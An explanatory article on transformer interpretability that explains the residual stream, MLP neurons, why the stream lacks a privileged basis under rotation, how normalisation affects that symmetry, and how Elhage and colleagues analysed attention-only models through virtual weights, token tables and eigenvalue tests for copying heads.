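# Transformer residual streams and the move from neurons to linear directions

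## What a residual stream, a neuron and a direction are

Mechanistic interpretability is a field of machine-learning research in which researchers try to work out what computation a trained neural network performs from its weights and internal values. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, a paper from the AI company Anthropic, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) compared this to reverse engineering a compiled program into source code that people can read. Researchers need a unit in which to describe the network, and they have mostly used either the neuron, a single number inside the network, or the direction, a fixed weighted combination of many such numbers. For language models, the choice came to depend on whether the axes in which a network stores its internal numbers mean anything in themselves. Elhage and colleagues argued that they do not in the residual stream, the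 vector through which all the layers of such a model communicate.

### The parts of a transformer

Almost all current large language models are transformers. A transformer language model receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. In GPT-like transformers, each position in the text can use information only from itself and earlier positions. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) concentrates on this form because of its success and popularity.

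The computation begins with the token embedding, a table that holds one vector (a list of numbers) for each token in the vocabulary. The small models that Elhage and colleagues trained had a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. The length of the vector, written d_model, ranges from hundreds in small models to tens of thousands in large ones.

This embedding is the first value of the residual stream at its position. The model then passes through a series of blocks, each with an attention layer followed by an MLP layer (short for multilayer perceptron; many papers call it the feed-forward network). Each layer computes a new vector from the current one and adds it on. Over one block:

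x_after = x_before + attention output + MLP output

Each layer adds to the stream without overwriting it, so at any depth the stream equals the embedding plus everything the layers have added so far. What a layer adds stays there unless a later layer adds its negative. Older papers call the stream's vectors embeddings at every depth. Elhage and colleagues preferred "residual stream", partly because the vector at one position often comes to hold information about tokens at other positions. Some recent designs differ. *Motif 3* (2026) describes a language model with four parallel streams instead of one, and according to *Ablate and Rescue* (2026), most interpretability methods do not transfer directly to such models.

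Attention layers move information between positions. Each consists of several attention heads that work side by side, typically 12 in Elhage and colleagues' small models. For a given position i, a head computes a weight A_ij for every position j up to i, by comparing the stream at i with the stream at j. The weights are never negative and sum to 1. The head then collects

head output at i = Σ_j A_ij W_OV x_j

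where W_OV is a matrix of learned weights. The weights A_ij determine which positions the head draws on, and W_OV determines what it takes from them and where in the stream at i the result goes. Elhage and colleagues often saw heads, for example, that copy some mixture of gender, number and tense from nearby words, which helps the model to pick the right pronoun or verb form.

The MLP layer, by contrast, works on each position separately, as *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) describes for the Llama family. After the last block comes the unembedding, a matrix W_U with one row per vocabulary token. It turns the final stream vector into one score per token, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that sum to 1. Because the layers only add to the stream, the logits are also a sum, which Ferrando and colleagues write as one term from the embedding,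 one from each attention head and one from each MLP layer.

Before a layer takes its input, the model normalises the stream vector. The common RMSNorm variant rescales the vector to a standard length without changing its direction. Elhage and colleagues leave normalisation out of their main formulas because it can be folded into the neighbouring weight matrices, except for a scaling factor that varies with the input.

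### Vectors, axes and directions

A vector of two numbers is an arrow on a sheet of paper, and a vector of 4,096 numbers is an arrow in a space of 4,096 dimensions. The numbers are the arrow's coordinates, which give how far it extends along each of a set of axes, called a basis. A model's native axes are the ones in which the computer stores the vector, one number per axis, but the same arrow can be described equally well on other axes. A rotation is a change from one set of perpendicular axes to another that changes the coordinates but keeps every length and angle. Mathematicians call this an orthogonal change of coordinates, a term that also covers mirror images.

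A direction is a vector of length 1. The dot product of a vector and a direction measures how much of that direction the vector contains. It is the sum of the products of their matching coordinates. *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2025) counts a direction as present in a vector when the dot product is well above zero.

An invented example shows why a researcher might care about directions that are not axes. Suppose a model had a residual stream of only two numbers. Suppose also that training had placed the property "this text is in French" along the direction (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1 because 0.36 + 0.64 = 1, and had placed formality along the perpendicular direction (−0.8, 0.6), with casual text on the negative side. A text that is French to degree 5 and neither formal nor casual then gets the vector 5 × (0.6,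 0.8) = (3, 4). Four texts might look like this:

| Text | Stored vector | Dot product with (0.6, 0.8): French | Dot product with (−0.8, 0.6): formality |
|---|---|---|---|
| French, neutral | (3, 4) | 5 | 0 |
| French, formal | (−1, 7) | 5 | 5 |
| English, casual | (4, −3) | 0 | −5 |
| English, very formal | (−8, 6) | 0 | 10 |

No cut-off on either coordinate separates the French texts from the English ones. The first coordinate is 3 and −1 for the French texts and 4 for an English one. The second is 4 and 7 for the French texts and 6 for the very formal English text. The dot product with (0.6, 0.8) separates the two languages exactly, because it adds the coordinates in proportions that cancel the contribution of formality.

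We could also rotate the axes so that (0.6, 0.8) becomes the first axis and (−0.8, 0.6) the second. The vector (3, 4) then becomes (5, 0), and (−1, 7) becomes (5, 5), so we can tell whether the text is French from the first coordinate alone. The rotation doesn't change lengths, and it doesn't change dot products as long as we rotate both vectors. For example, (0.6, 0.8) becomes (1, 0), and its dot product with (5, 0) is still 5.

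A later layer computes the amount of French in the same way. Every layer first multiplies the stream by a weight matrix, which means taking the stream's dot product with each row of the matrix. If one of the rows is (0.6, 0.8), that row's dot product is the amount of French. Researchers say that a layer "reads" a direction when it takes this dot product, and "writes" a direction when it adds a multiple of it to the stream. The arithmetic is the same for (0.6, 0.8) as for (1, 0).

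A two-dimensional space has at most two mutually perpendicular directions. A real model may need to represent far more properties than its stream has dimensions. Many researchers think that it then represents them along directions that are only nearly perpendicular, which they call superposition.

### Inside an MLP layer

The MLP layer takes dot products too, and then does something that attention heads do not do to the vectors they move: it applies a nonlinear function to each coordinate on its own. In its plain form the layer computes

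a = σ(W_I x)

output = W_O a

Here x is the stream vector, W_I is the input matrix and σ is the nonlinearity. The original transformer used ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. GPT models use GELU, a smooth variant. The vector a holds the MLP activations. According to Elhage and colleagues, it is usually four times as long as x, so a stream of 768 numbers gives 3,072 activations. The output matrix W_O projects the activations back to the length of the stream, and the model adds the result to the stream.

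Each coordinate of a is a neuron. Some writers use the word for any stored number in the network, but Ferrando and colleagues keep it for values that have just passed through a coordinate-by-coordinate nonlinearity and call the numbers in other vectors "units" or "dimensions". A neuron in this sense has a row of W_I, which determines what it reads, and a column of W_O, which determines what it writes. Ferrando and colleagues rewrite the layer's output as a sum over neurons, where each term is a neuron's activation times its column of W_O.

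In the invented example, a ReLU neuron whose row of W_I is (0.6, 0.8) would have activations of 5, 5, 0 and 0 on the four texts. The property, which was not aligned with any axis of the residual stream, would be aligned with a single axis of the MLP activations. Whether real neurons match properties this neatly is an empirical question.

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the activations, which are the hidden values before the projection back down, from the output, which is the shorter vector after it. The nonlinearity acts on the coordinates of the activations. The projection, W_O, then mixes those coordinates together before the model adds the output to the stream.

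Most current models use a gated variant of the layer. Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, proposed it for transformers, building on an earlier gated layer from 2016. It has two input matrices:

a = σ(W_gate x) ⊙ (W_up x)

The symbol ⊙ means multiplying two vectors coordinate by coordinate, the first number of one by the first number of the other, and so on. The output is again W_O a, though papers on gated models often write W_down for the output matrix. Because the gated layer has three matrices instead of two, Shazeer cut its neurons by a third to keep the number of weights about the same. In his test model, which had a 768-dimensional stream, the gated layer had 2,048 neurons and the plain layer had 3,072, and each had about 4.7 million weights. The best gated versions predicted held-out text somewhat better, with a log-perplexity of 1.633 to 1.636 against 1.677 for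 ReLU (lower is better). Shazeer had no explanation for the gain and attributed it to "divine benevolence".

The most widely used version of the gated layer is now SwiGLU, whose σ multiplies each number by its own sigmoid. *Prox* (2026) lists Qwen3, Llama 3 and Mistral among the models that use it. Google's Gemma models use a similar layer with GELU in the gate. Other changes since 2019 have been modest enough that Raschka, in *The Big LLM Architecture Comparison*, finds recent open models structurally very similar to GPT-2.

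A plain neuron reads one direction, while a gated neuron reads two, and its activation is the product of the results. Gerstner and Schütze describe a neuron whose gate vector corresponds to "the next word is a verb" and whose other input vector corresponds to the particular word *review*. If the dot product with the gate vector is 5, a strong expectation of a verb, SwiGLU's σ turns it into about 4.97. A dot product of 2 with the *review* vector then gives an activation of about 9.9. A dot product of −2 gives about −9.9, and the neuron subtracts its output vector from the stream instead of adding it. If the dot product with the gate vector is −5 and the one with the *review* vector is 2, the activation is only about −0.07. So a gated neuron can be strongly active with either sign, and a researcher who collects only the texts with the highest activations will miss the strongly negative ones.

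### Features

The literature calls properties like these (French, formality, an expected verb) features, but there is no generally agreed definition. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) define a feature as a scalar function of the input, which covers almost any number in the network. They reserve "meaningful feature" for one that responds to a property somebody can put into words. Ferrando and colleagues define features as human-interpretable properties of the input. This may be too narrow, since a network may well track properties that nobody has named yet. As a mild example, Olah and colleagues unexpectedly found detectors for places where fine texture borders on smooth texture, and afterwards recognised them as a way to find the edges of objects against a blurred background. As a working definition, a feature is a property of the input that the network represents, whether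 or not any single neuron corresponds to it.

In their "circuits" work on InceptionV1, an image classifier, Olah and colleagues mostly treated single neurons as the units to study, though they allowed that a feature could be any direction in a layer. InceptionV1 has around 10,000 neurons, according to Distill, the online journal that published the work. By the end of 2021 Olah was at Anthropic, where he and others were asking whether the same approach would work in language models.

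## The 2021 argument that the residual stream has no special axes

In the image classifiers that Olah and colleagues had studied, a nonlinearity acts separately on each number in a layer, so it was at least reasonable to ask what each number represented. By contrast, apart from a normalisation step, a transformer's layers only multiply the residual stream by matrices and add to it. Elhage and colleagues noted in 2021 that this is unusual, since even ResNets, the most similar design in widespread use, apply nonlinear functions to their residual stream or wherever a layer reads it. They concluded that a transformer's residual stream has no "privileged basis", because "we could rotate it by rotating all the matrices interacting with it" without changing the model's behaviour.

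If the residual stream has no special axes, there is no more reason to expect the 700th number in it to have its own meaning than to expect this of any other weighted combination of the numbers. The argument is a short piece of algebra, and people have both overstated and understated what it proves.

### Rotating every matrix that touches the stream

Let R be a matrix that rotates the residual stream. Its transpose R^T (R with its rows and columns swapped) undoes the rotation, so R^T R x = x for every vector x. We leave out normalisation for now.

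To build a copy of a trained model, we replace each matrix W that writes to the stream with RW and each matrix W that reads from it with WR^T. The matrices that write are the embedding W_E, the output matrix of each attention head and the output matrix W_O of each MLP layer. The matrices that read are the unembedding W_U, the MLP input matrix W_I (both input matrices in a gated layer), and W_Q, W_K and W_V in each attention head. W_Q and W_K produce the vectors the head compares, and W_V produces the vector it moves. A head's combined matrix W_OV both reads and writes, so it becomes R W_OV R^T. We then run the copy on the same text as the original model.

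1. **Embedding.** Where the original model starts with the vector x, the copy starts with Rx.
2. **Attention scores.** A head scores position j from position i by the dot product of a query, W_Q x_i, and a key, W_K x_j. In the copy the query is W_Q R^T R x_i = W_Q x_i, and the key is likewise the same as before. The scores agree, so the weights A_ij agree.
3. **Head outputs.** The copy's head adds Σ_j A_ij (R W_OV R^T)(R x_j) = R Σ_j A_ij W_OV x_j, which is the original output, rotated.
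4. **Addition.** Rx plus a rotated output is R times the original sum, so the copy's stream is still the original stream, rotated.
5. **MLP layer.** The neurons receive W_I R^T R x = W_I x, exactly what they received before. Their activations a are identical, and the layer adds R W_O a.
6. **Logits.** Steps 2 to 5 repeat up to the last block, and the unembedding then gives W_U R^T R x = W_U x.

The copy gives each possible next token the same probability as the original does. Of the values computed when the model runs, only those in the residual stream differ.

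The invented French example from the previous section illustrates this. The neutral French text has the stream vector (3, 4). A ReLU neuron reads the French direction (0.6, 0.8) and writes along (0, 1), and some vocabulary token has the unembedding row (1, 0). We choose R to be the rotation that turns the French direction onto the first axis.

| Quantity | Original | Rotated copy |
|---|---|---|
| Stream before the MLP layer | (3, 4) | (5, 0) |
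| Neuron's input weights | (0.6, 0.8) | (1, 0) |
| Neuron's activation | 5 | 5 |
| Neuron's output weights | (0, 1) | (0.8, 0.6) |
| Stream after the MLP layer | (3, 9) | (9, 3) |
| Token's unembedding row | (1, 0) | (0.6, −0.8) |
| Token's logit | 3 | 3 |

R has to be the same at every depth because the stream is a running sum, and layers that wrote in different coordinates would scramble it. Elhage and colleagues' models also add a fixed vector for each position just before the query and key matrices, so the copy has to use rotated versions of those vectors too.

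The argument also assumes that every matrix is free to change. It still holds when a model uses one table for both embedding and unembedding, because rotating the table rotates both, but it fails if that table is frozen. *Off-Axis, On Purpose* (2026), which studies the effect of inserting rotations between layers, holds such a shared table fixed, leaving no weight that can absorb a rotation at the output. In such a model, the frozen table determines the coordinates of the stream.

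### Why an elementwise nonlinearity blocks the rotation

Rotating the stream leaves the MLP activations as they were, number for number. Suppose we now try to rotate the neurons as well. Write z for the vector of inputs to the neurons, z = W_I x, and take a layer of two ReLU neurons with z = (1, −1). A rotation by 45 degrees gives different results before and after the ReLU:

rotate, then ReLU: (1, −1) → (1.41, 0) → (1.41, 0)

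ReLU, then rotate: (1, −1) → (1, 0) → (0.71, 0.71)

So the next matrix can't recover the original activations, whether by rotating back or in any other way. In the original layer, z = (1, −1) activates one neuron and z = (0, −2) activates none. In the rotated layer, z = (0, −2) becomes (1.41, −1.41), and ReLU turns that into (1.41, 0), the same activations that z = (1, −1) produces. Anything computed from those activations is therefore the same for both inputs.

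In *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022) worked out which changes of coordinates can pass through an activation function σ, meaning the invertible matrices A for which some matrix B satisfies σ(Az) = Bσ(z) for every z. If σ is the identity, any invertible A qualifies. If σ is nonlinear (and smooth except at a few points), A can only reorder the coordinates and rescale each one separately.

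The proof is short. Differentiating the i-th output with respect to z_j gives

σ′(Σ_k A_ik z_k) · A_ij = B_ij · σ′(z_j)

Suppose A_ij is not zero, and z_j stays fixed while the other inputs vary. The right-hand side is then constant, so the left-hand side must be too. If row i of A had a second non-zero entry, the number inside σ′ on the left would take every possible value, and the left-hand side could stay constant only if σ had the same slope everywhere. Because σ is not a straight line, each row of A has a single non-zero entry.

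We can list the neurons in any order without changing the layer's output, as long as we reorder the rows of W_I and the columns of W_O in the same way. Whether we can also rescale the neurons depends on σ. ReLU(cz) equals c ReLU(z) for any positive c, so under ReLU we can multiply a neuron's input weights by c and divide its output weights by c. GELU curves near zero, and Godfrey and colleagues show that it allows only reordering. In a gated layer, the second input vector passes through no nonlinearity, so we can multiply it by any non-zero number, including −1, and divide the output vector by the same number. The sign of a gated neuron's activation on a single text is therefore a convention, but whether its sign differs between two texts is not.

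None of these changes mixes one neuron with another. Godfrey and colleagues prove a stronger result for ReLU. The remaining symmetries map each neuron's axis to a neuron's axis, but they don't map any finite set of directions to itself if the set includes an off-axis direction. For instance, repeatedly doubling the first coordinate sends (1, 1) to (2, 1), then (4, 1), and so on, giving a new direction each time. One could therefore recover the neurons' axes from the symmetries alone, which is impossible for the residual stream.

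They also checked the algebra on small image classifiers with about 87% accuracy. They transformed the inputs to one ReLU layer, froze the network up to that point and trained the rest for another 50 epochs to see how well the later layers could compensate. The networks lost significantly less accuracy after random reordering and rescaling than after random rotation.

A rotation of the residual stream can be absorbed into the matrices that write to it, but a rotation of the MLP activations can't, because there is no matrix between σ and W_O. We could rotate the activations after the nonlinearity and let W_O rotate them back without changing the output, but the first rotation would have to be added to the network as a separate step. *GaugeQuant* (2026), a paper on storing models at lower numerical precision, makes the same distinction between attention values, where the weights absorb the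 rotation completely, and MLP activations, where they can't.

### Which vectors have a privileged basis

Elhage and colleagues say a vector has a privileged basis when something in the architecture, such as a sparse activation function like ReLU, encourages features to line up with the vector's axes. They sorted all the vectors in a transformer by whether they have a privileged basis.

| Vector | One coordinate per | Privileged basis | Why |
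|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens (1 for the token present, 0 for the rest) | vocabulary entry | yes | each axis is a particular token |
| Logits | vocabulary entry | yes | each axis is a particular token |
| Attention pattern | position | yes | each axis is a place in the text |
| MLP activations | neuron | yes | the nonlinearity acts on each axis |
| Residual stream | stored number, d_model in all | no | layers touch it only through matrices |
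| Head outputs, MLP outputs | stored number, d_model in all | no | an output matrix has just mixed the axes |
| Queries, keys, values | stored number, often 64 or 128 per head | no | the matrices on either side can trade a rotation |

The reasons in the last column follow from the algebra above. Elhage and colleagues list only tokens, attention patterns and MLP activations in their prose, and add the logits in their table of variables.

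Tokens, logits, attention patterns and MLP activations all have privileged axes. The axes of the first three are the easiest to read, because we know before training that a certain coordinate stands for the token "cat" or the fifth word of the text. Only the MLP activations have axes that are privileged but whose meanings nobody knows in advance, so they are the only vectors in the model where a researcher could hope to discover a learned feature by looking at one coordinate at a time.

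Elhage and colleagues thought it didn't really make sense to study individual coordinates of the vectors marked "no" as if they were neurons. Researchers can still study such vectors, as they had long done with word embeddings, but they have to find the interesting directions some other way. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of subtracting the vector for "woman" from the vector for "man" to get a gender direction.

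We can change the coordinates of queries and keys even more freely than those of the stream. A head uses queries and keys only through their dot product, which stays the same if we multiply W_Q by any invertible matrix G and W_K by the inverse transpose of G. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025), a survey, describes this as the basic symmetry of attention. Each head can have a different G, while the whole model shares one set of coordinates for the stream.

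This part of the 2021 classification needs amending for the many current models that encode token position with rotary position embedding. This method rotates the coordinates of queries and keys in fixed pairs, by an angle that depends on the position. A change of coordinates must preserve those pairs, and *GaugeQuant* shows that this allows only a separate rotation within each pair. A head with 64-dimensional queries then has 32 free angles, compared with 2,016 for a general rotation. Each pair defines a fixed plane, but no axis within that plane is special. Values are unaffected and can still be rotated freely.

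### What normalisation does to the argument

The derivation above leaves out the normalisation before each layer, part of which acts on each coordinate separately. Whether the symmetry still holds exactly depends on the type of normalisation the model uses.

LayerNorm, which GPT-2 uses, takes a vector x of d numbers and does four things. It subtracts their mean from each of them, divides the result by the standard deviation, multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain of its own, and adds a learned offset. Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues (2024), in *SliceGPT*, write this in a form equivalent to

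LayerNorm(x) = √d · diag(α) · Mx / ‖Mx‖ + β

Here M is the matrix that subtracts the mean, ‖Mx‖ is the length of Mx, diag(α) applies the gains and β is the offset.

The division favours no particular axes because it depends only on the vector's length. Rotation preserves length, so normalising and then rotating gives the same result as rotating and then normalising. Real implementations add a tiny constant under the square root to avoid dividing by zero, which does not affect this result.

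The gains do depend on the axes, because each stored coordinate has its own. If D is the diagonal matrix of gains, a rotated copy would need the matrix R D R^T in its place, and that is generally not diagonal, so a list of gains can't represent it. *Off-Axis, On Purpose* accordingly counts the gains among the things that a rotation can't be absorbed into. But the next reading matrix can take up the difference. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024) replaces the reading matrix W by W D R^T D⁻¹. With n for the normalised vector, the copy then computes

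(W D R^T D⁻¹)(D R n) = W D n

The copy computes the same thing as the original, provided no gain is zero. The offset is a constant that the copy can adjust. So the gains fix the coordinates only if the model's reading matrices cannot change.

LayerNorm's mean subtraction complicates the argument. It turns the vector (1, 2, 6), whose mean is 3, into (−2, −1, 3). Geometrically, this removes the vector's component along (1, 1, 1)/√3, the direction with equal coordinates. Most rotations move that direction, so LayerNorm in the rotated copy of the model would remove a different part of the stream. The copy matches the original exactly only for rotations that send the all-ones vector to itself or to its negative.

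Ashkboos and colleagues avoid this problem by moving the subtraction. Because the stream is a sum, subtracting the mean from everything layers write into it has the same effect as subtracting it when a layer reads. They multiply each writing matrix by M, subtract the mean from the embeddings and fold the gains into the reading matrices. This leaves only the division between the layers and does not change the network's output. They then prove, by stepping through the forward pass much as we did above, that any rotation leaves the converted model's predictions the same.

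A model that uses LayerNorm in its original form has one special direction in its residual stream. That direction makes the same angle with every axis, so it gives no reason to expect a feature to lie along any particular axis.

RMSNorm, the variant in many newer models, leaves out the subtraction. In its simplest form it has one learned scale α for the whole vector:

RMSNorm(x) = α · x / RMS(x), where RMS(x) = √((x₁² + … + x_d²)/d)

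Elhage, Lasenby and Olah observed in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (2023) that this operation is the same in any rotated coordinates, and they used it to test the symmetry on a trained transformer. They drew a random rotation, multiplied it or its transpose into every matrix that reads from or writes to the stream, and measured the test loss again. The baseline loss was about 3.02 nats (a unit of prediction error). The rotated models were slightly worse on average, but by far less than the differences between models trained from different random starting weights. In theory the rotation has no effect, so the small increase in loss is probably rounding error.

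Engineers have since used this symmetry in large models. SliceGPT rotates the stream so that its first axes carry most of the variation, then deletes the last ones. With this method, Ashkboos and colleagues removed up to 25% of the parameters of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model while keeping 99% of its performance on tasks it was given no examples of. The rotation doesn't change the model's output, so any loss in performance comes from the deletion. *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) starts from the same symmetry, and *ARO* (2026) uses it to design training algorithms.

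### Rotations or any invertible map

In 2021 Elhage and colleagues described rotating the stream. *Toy Models of Superposition* made the broader claim that applying a random linear map M to a word embedding, and its inverse M⁻¹ to the weights that follow, gives an identical model. In 2023 Elhage and colleagues wrote that one could transform the stream by "an arbitrary full-rank linear transformation", which means any invertible map, including those that stretch and shear.

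Without normalisation the broader claim is correct. Nothing in the six steps above depended on R being a rotation, apart from the fact that R^T undoes it, and for a general map S we can put S⁻¹ in its place. With normalisation it fails. Let S double the first coordinate, and take two of the invented texts:

| Stream vector x | Sx | Length of x | Length of Sx | Size after normalising and undoing S |
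|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 4) | (6, 4) | 5 | 7.21 | 0.69 |
| (4, −3) | (8, −3) | 5 | 8.54 | 0.59 |

In the original model, both normalised vectors have length 1. In the copy, the layer receives vectors that point in the right direction but are too short by an amount that varies between texts, so no fixed matrix can correct them. The 2021 paper had set aside this kind of variable scaling. The 2023 wording is too strong unless we ignore that scaling. The problem does not affect the 2023 experiments, which used only rotations.

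| Normalisation | Changes of coordinates that leave the predictions exactly the same |
|---|---|
| None | any invertible map |
| RMSNorm, one scale | any rotation |
| RMSNorm, a gain for each coordinate | any rotation, if the reading matrices absorb the gains |
| LayerNorm | rotations that keep the all-ones direction, up to sign; any rotation after conversion to RMSNorm |

The difference matters to anyone who measures the angle between two directions in the stream, because general invertible maps change angles.

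### How far the argument reaches

The argument starts from one trained model and constructs others with the same behaviour, but it doesn't establish which of them training will produce. If training had produced the rotated copy in the invented example, the first coordinate would have been interpretable. Concluding that an actual model's coordinates are meaningless requires the further premise that training doesn't favour any axes.

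In 2023, Elhage and colleagues made explicit the premise that the stream's coordinates are arbitrary. If they are, a large feature should spread across all d coordinates and contribute about 1/√d of its size to each, which is under 3% for the 1,280-dimensional stream of their main model. Trained transformers do not quite fit this picture because a few coordinates take extreme values, which the team provisionally attributed to the optimiser, the procedure that updates the weights.

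The 2021 argument doesn't imply that separate training runs produce rotated copies of one another, because two runs could learn different functions. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) proposes that transformers of the same architecture do learn the same function up to a rotation of the stream, and that this rotation can be estimated from a single batch of activations. Directions tied to shared input and output weights are not rotated. The evidence comes from small models, ranging from a two-layer transformer to Pythia-70m, which has about 70 million parameters. Even in these models, the match is between activations, and the weights do not line up in the same way.

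Godfrey and colleagues ran a comparable test on neurons. They joined the first half of one small image classifier to the second half of another, trained from a different random start, and allowed only a reordering and rescaling of neurons where the halves met. At all but one layer, the hybrid's accuracy came within 10 percentage points of the originals. When they allowed any linear map plus a constant shift, the hybrid lost almost no accuracy. So training tends to produce similar neurons, but a fair part of what two networks share isn't in matching neurons.

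The symmetry shows only that if features in the stream are directions, there is no architectural reason for them to be the native axes. It doesn't show that features are directions. If a model stored the day of the week as seven points around a circle in the stream, the rotated copy would store them around a rotated circle, and every R would still cancel.

Elhage and colleagues argued in 2022 for a separate hypothesis, that features are directions. A neuron takes the dot product of its weights and the incoming activations, so the result grows as the activations better match the template its weights define. If a feature lies along a direction, any neuron in the next layer can use it in one step, whereas other encodings take several layers to unpack. A model that gives each property its own direction may also generalise better to combinations it has not seen. These arguments concern efficiency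 and do not prove the hypothesis, and Elhage and colleagues also construct a small working example of a non-linear representation.

Another response to the symmetry, proposed in *Toward Manifest Relationality in Transformers via Symmetry Reduction* (2026), is to rewrite transformer computation using only quantities that no rotation changes. One such quantity is the dot product between the direction that one layer writes and the direction that a later layer reads. A single direction in the stream does not qualify, because its coordinates change with R.

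The argument also doesn't establish that neurons mean anything. The algebra shows that the nonlinearity makes the neurons' axes distinguishable from all others. Elhage and colleagues' definition of "privileged" also requires the architecture to encourage features to line up with those axes. Such an incentive is plausible because ReLU cuts off each neuron separately, so a feature with its own neuron can have its own threshold, while features that share a neuron must share a threshold. But other pressures may outweigh this incentive, and a layer with more features to represent than neurons can't give each feature its own neuron. *Toy Models of Superposition* therefore treats a privileged basis as a minimal condition for asking whether a neuron is interpretable, and adds that features often fail to align with the axes even when the basis is privileged.

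## How the 2021 paper worked without neurons, and what it left unexplained

Even if the residual stream's coordinates are arbitrary, a researcher can still measure how strongly one part of a model affects another, because the result doesn't depend on those coordinates. Elhage and colleagues based their analysis on such measurements. They multiplied weight matrices together until the product no longer depended on the stream's coordinates and both of its ends had axes with a known meaning, usually vocabulary tokens.

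### Virtual weights

A neuron in an early MLP layer writes along its column of W_O, and a neuron in a later layer reads with its row of W_I. The dot product of that row and column gives the strength of the direct connection between the two neurons. The matrix W_I W_O, with W_I from the later layer and W_O from the earlier one, holds this number for every pair. Elhage and colleagues call its entries virtual weights, because they behave like weights between two layers that the architecture connects only through the stream.

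In the invented example, one neuron writes along (0, 1). Suppose a neuron in a later layer reads the French direction, (0.6, 0.8). The virtual weight between them is 0.8, so an activation of 5 in the first neuron adds 4 to the input of the second. In the rotated copy of the model, these vectors are (0.8, 0.6) and (1, 0), and their dot product is still 0.8. Any rotation R cancels, since (W_I R^T)(R W_O) = W_I W_O.

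A virtual weight includes only the direct path and leaves out whatever the layers in between compute from the early neuron's output. Elhage and colleagues also warn that the variable scaling in normalisation makes paths through different sets of layers hard to compare.

A large virtual weight is also not necessarily useful. With a 768-dimensional stream and 3,072 neurons per layer, W_I W_O has about 9.4 million entries but a rank of at most 768, so training can't set the entries independently. Anthropic researchers still work with virtual weights. A 2026 article in the Transformer Circuits Thread, the company's online series on interpretability, gives an example from a one-layer model that can complete the word ACETYLCHOLINE. On the direct path from the token "IN" to the logits, the largest virtual weight is for the ending "utions", which doesn't help complete this word. The article therefore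 distinguishes the size of a weight's effect on the outputs from its effect on the loss, which takes a lot of compute to measure.

### A one-layer model as tables of tokens

The models in the 2021 paper had attention layers but no MLP layers, which made it possible to multiply out nearly all of their computation. The simplest case has no layers and only embeds a token and unembeds it again. Its logits therefore come from the matrix W_U W_E, which has one row and one column per vocabulary token. Such a model can at best learn which tokens tend to follow which. The same term appears in every larger transformer, where it often helps predict pairs that general grammar rules don't, such as "Obama" after "Barack".

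Now add one attention layer. Let t_j be the vector with a 1 for the token at position j and 0 elsewhere. After the layer, the stream at position i is

x_i = W_E t_i + Σ_h Σ_j A^h_ij W_OV^h W_E t_j

where h runs over the heads. Multiplying by the unembedding gives the logits:

logits_i = W_U W_E t_i + Σ_h Σ_j A^h_ij (W_U W_OV^h W_E) t_j

Elhage and colleagues call this step path expansion, because it turns a product of layers into a sum in which each term follows one route from an input token to the output. The attention scores expand too. Leaving out position, a head scores token t_j from token t_i by

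t_i^T (W_E^T W_Q^T W_K W_E) t_j

Each head reduces to two token-by-token tables. The first, W_E^T W_Q^T W_K W_E, gives how strongly each token attends to each earlier token. The second, W_U W_OV W_E, gives how attending to a token changes the logit of every possible next token. Rotating the residual stream leaves both tables unchanged.

Combining an entry from each table gives what the paper calls a skip-trigram, a pattern of the form "source … destination, next token". For example, if "keep" is the source and "in" is the destination, a head can raise the logit of "mind". In one of the paper's examples, a head raises the logit of "nes" after "K" when "Israel" appears earlier in the text, as in Knesset, the Israeli parliament.

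The tables also let the team predict mistakes. The source token alone determines which logits a head raises or lowers, and the destination token only determines how much attention the source gets. So if one head raises the probability of both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay", it must also raise the probability of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". Elhage and colleagues often found such errors when they looked through the weights.

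The pair of tables is exact, but it isn't a complete description, because it can't be read as a list of skip-trigrams with fixed strengths. A head's attention weights sum to 1, so the strength of one skip-trigram depends on everything else in the text. If "keep" has a score of 3 and nine other tokens have a score of 0, "keep" gets 69% of the attention. If one of the nine had a score of 5 instead, "keep" would get 11%, and its effect on the next token would shrink to about a sixth.

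The tables' size is the other obstacle, since each has about 2.5 billion entries, one for every pair of vocabulary tokens. Elhage and colleagues said they understood the one-layer model the way one understands a very large database, in that they fully understood the algorithm but its contents were far too large for anyone to hold in mind.

### Testing whether a head copies

To summarise the tables, the team looked for a behaviour that seemed to dominate them. Many heads raised the logit of whatever token they attended to, making the model more likely to repeat it. Testing for this automatically requires a number that is large when a matrix maps inputs to themselves.

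The 2021 paper used eigenvalues to look for copying in attention heads. An eigenvector of a matrix M is a vector v that M only rescales, Mv = λv, and the factor λ is its eigenvalue. When M is W_U W_OV W_E, v is a weighted combination of tokens, and a positive λ means that attending to this combination raises the logits of the same combination. For example, v might weight plural words positively and singular words negatively, so that each group promotes its own members and suppresses the other group. A copying matrix should have mostly positive eigenvalues, whereas a random matrix should have as many positive as negative ones, and many complex ones.

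Computing these numbers doesn't require the full table of 2.5 billion entries. AB and BA have the same non-zero eigenvalues, so W_U W_O W_V W_E has the same non-zero eigenvalues as W_V W_E W_U W_O, which is only a 64 × 64 matrix for a 64-dimensional head.

In the model they examined, 10 of 12 heads appeared to be copying to a significant degree, which agreed with what the team saw when they read the largest entries of the tables. But they doubted that the statistic captured exactly what they meant by copying. A matrix can have only positive eigenvalues and still lower the logit of a token that the head attends to. An invented vocabulary of two tokens is enough to show it:

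| | Head attends to A | Head attends to B |
|---|---|---|
| Change in logit of A | −1 | −2 |
| Change in logit of B | 3 | 4 |

The eigenvalues are 1 and 2, yet attending to A makes A less likely. This happens because the eigenvectors, (1, −1) and (2, −3), point in nearly the same direction. The eigenvalues always add up to the sum of the diagonal entries (here −1 + 4 = 3), so all-positive eigenvalues guarantee copying only on average.

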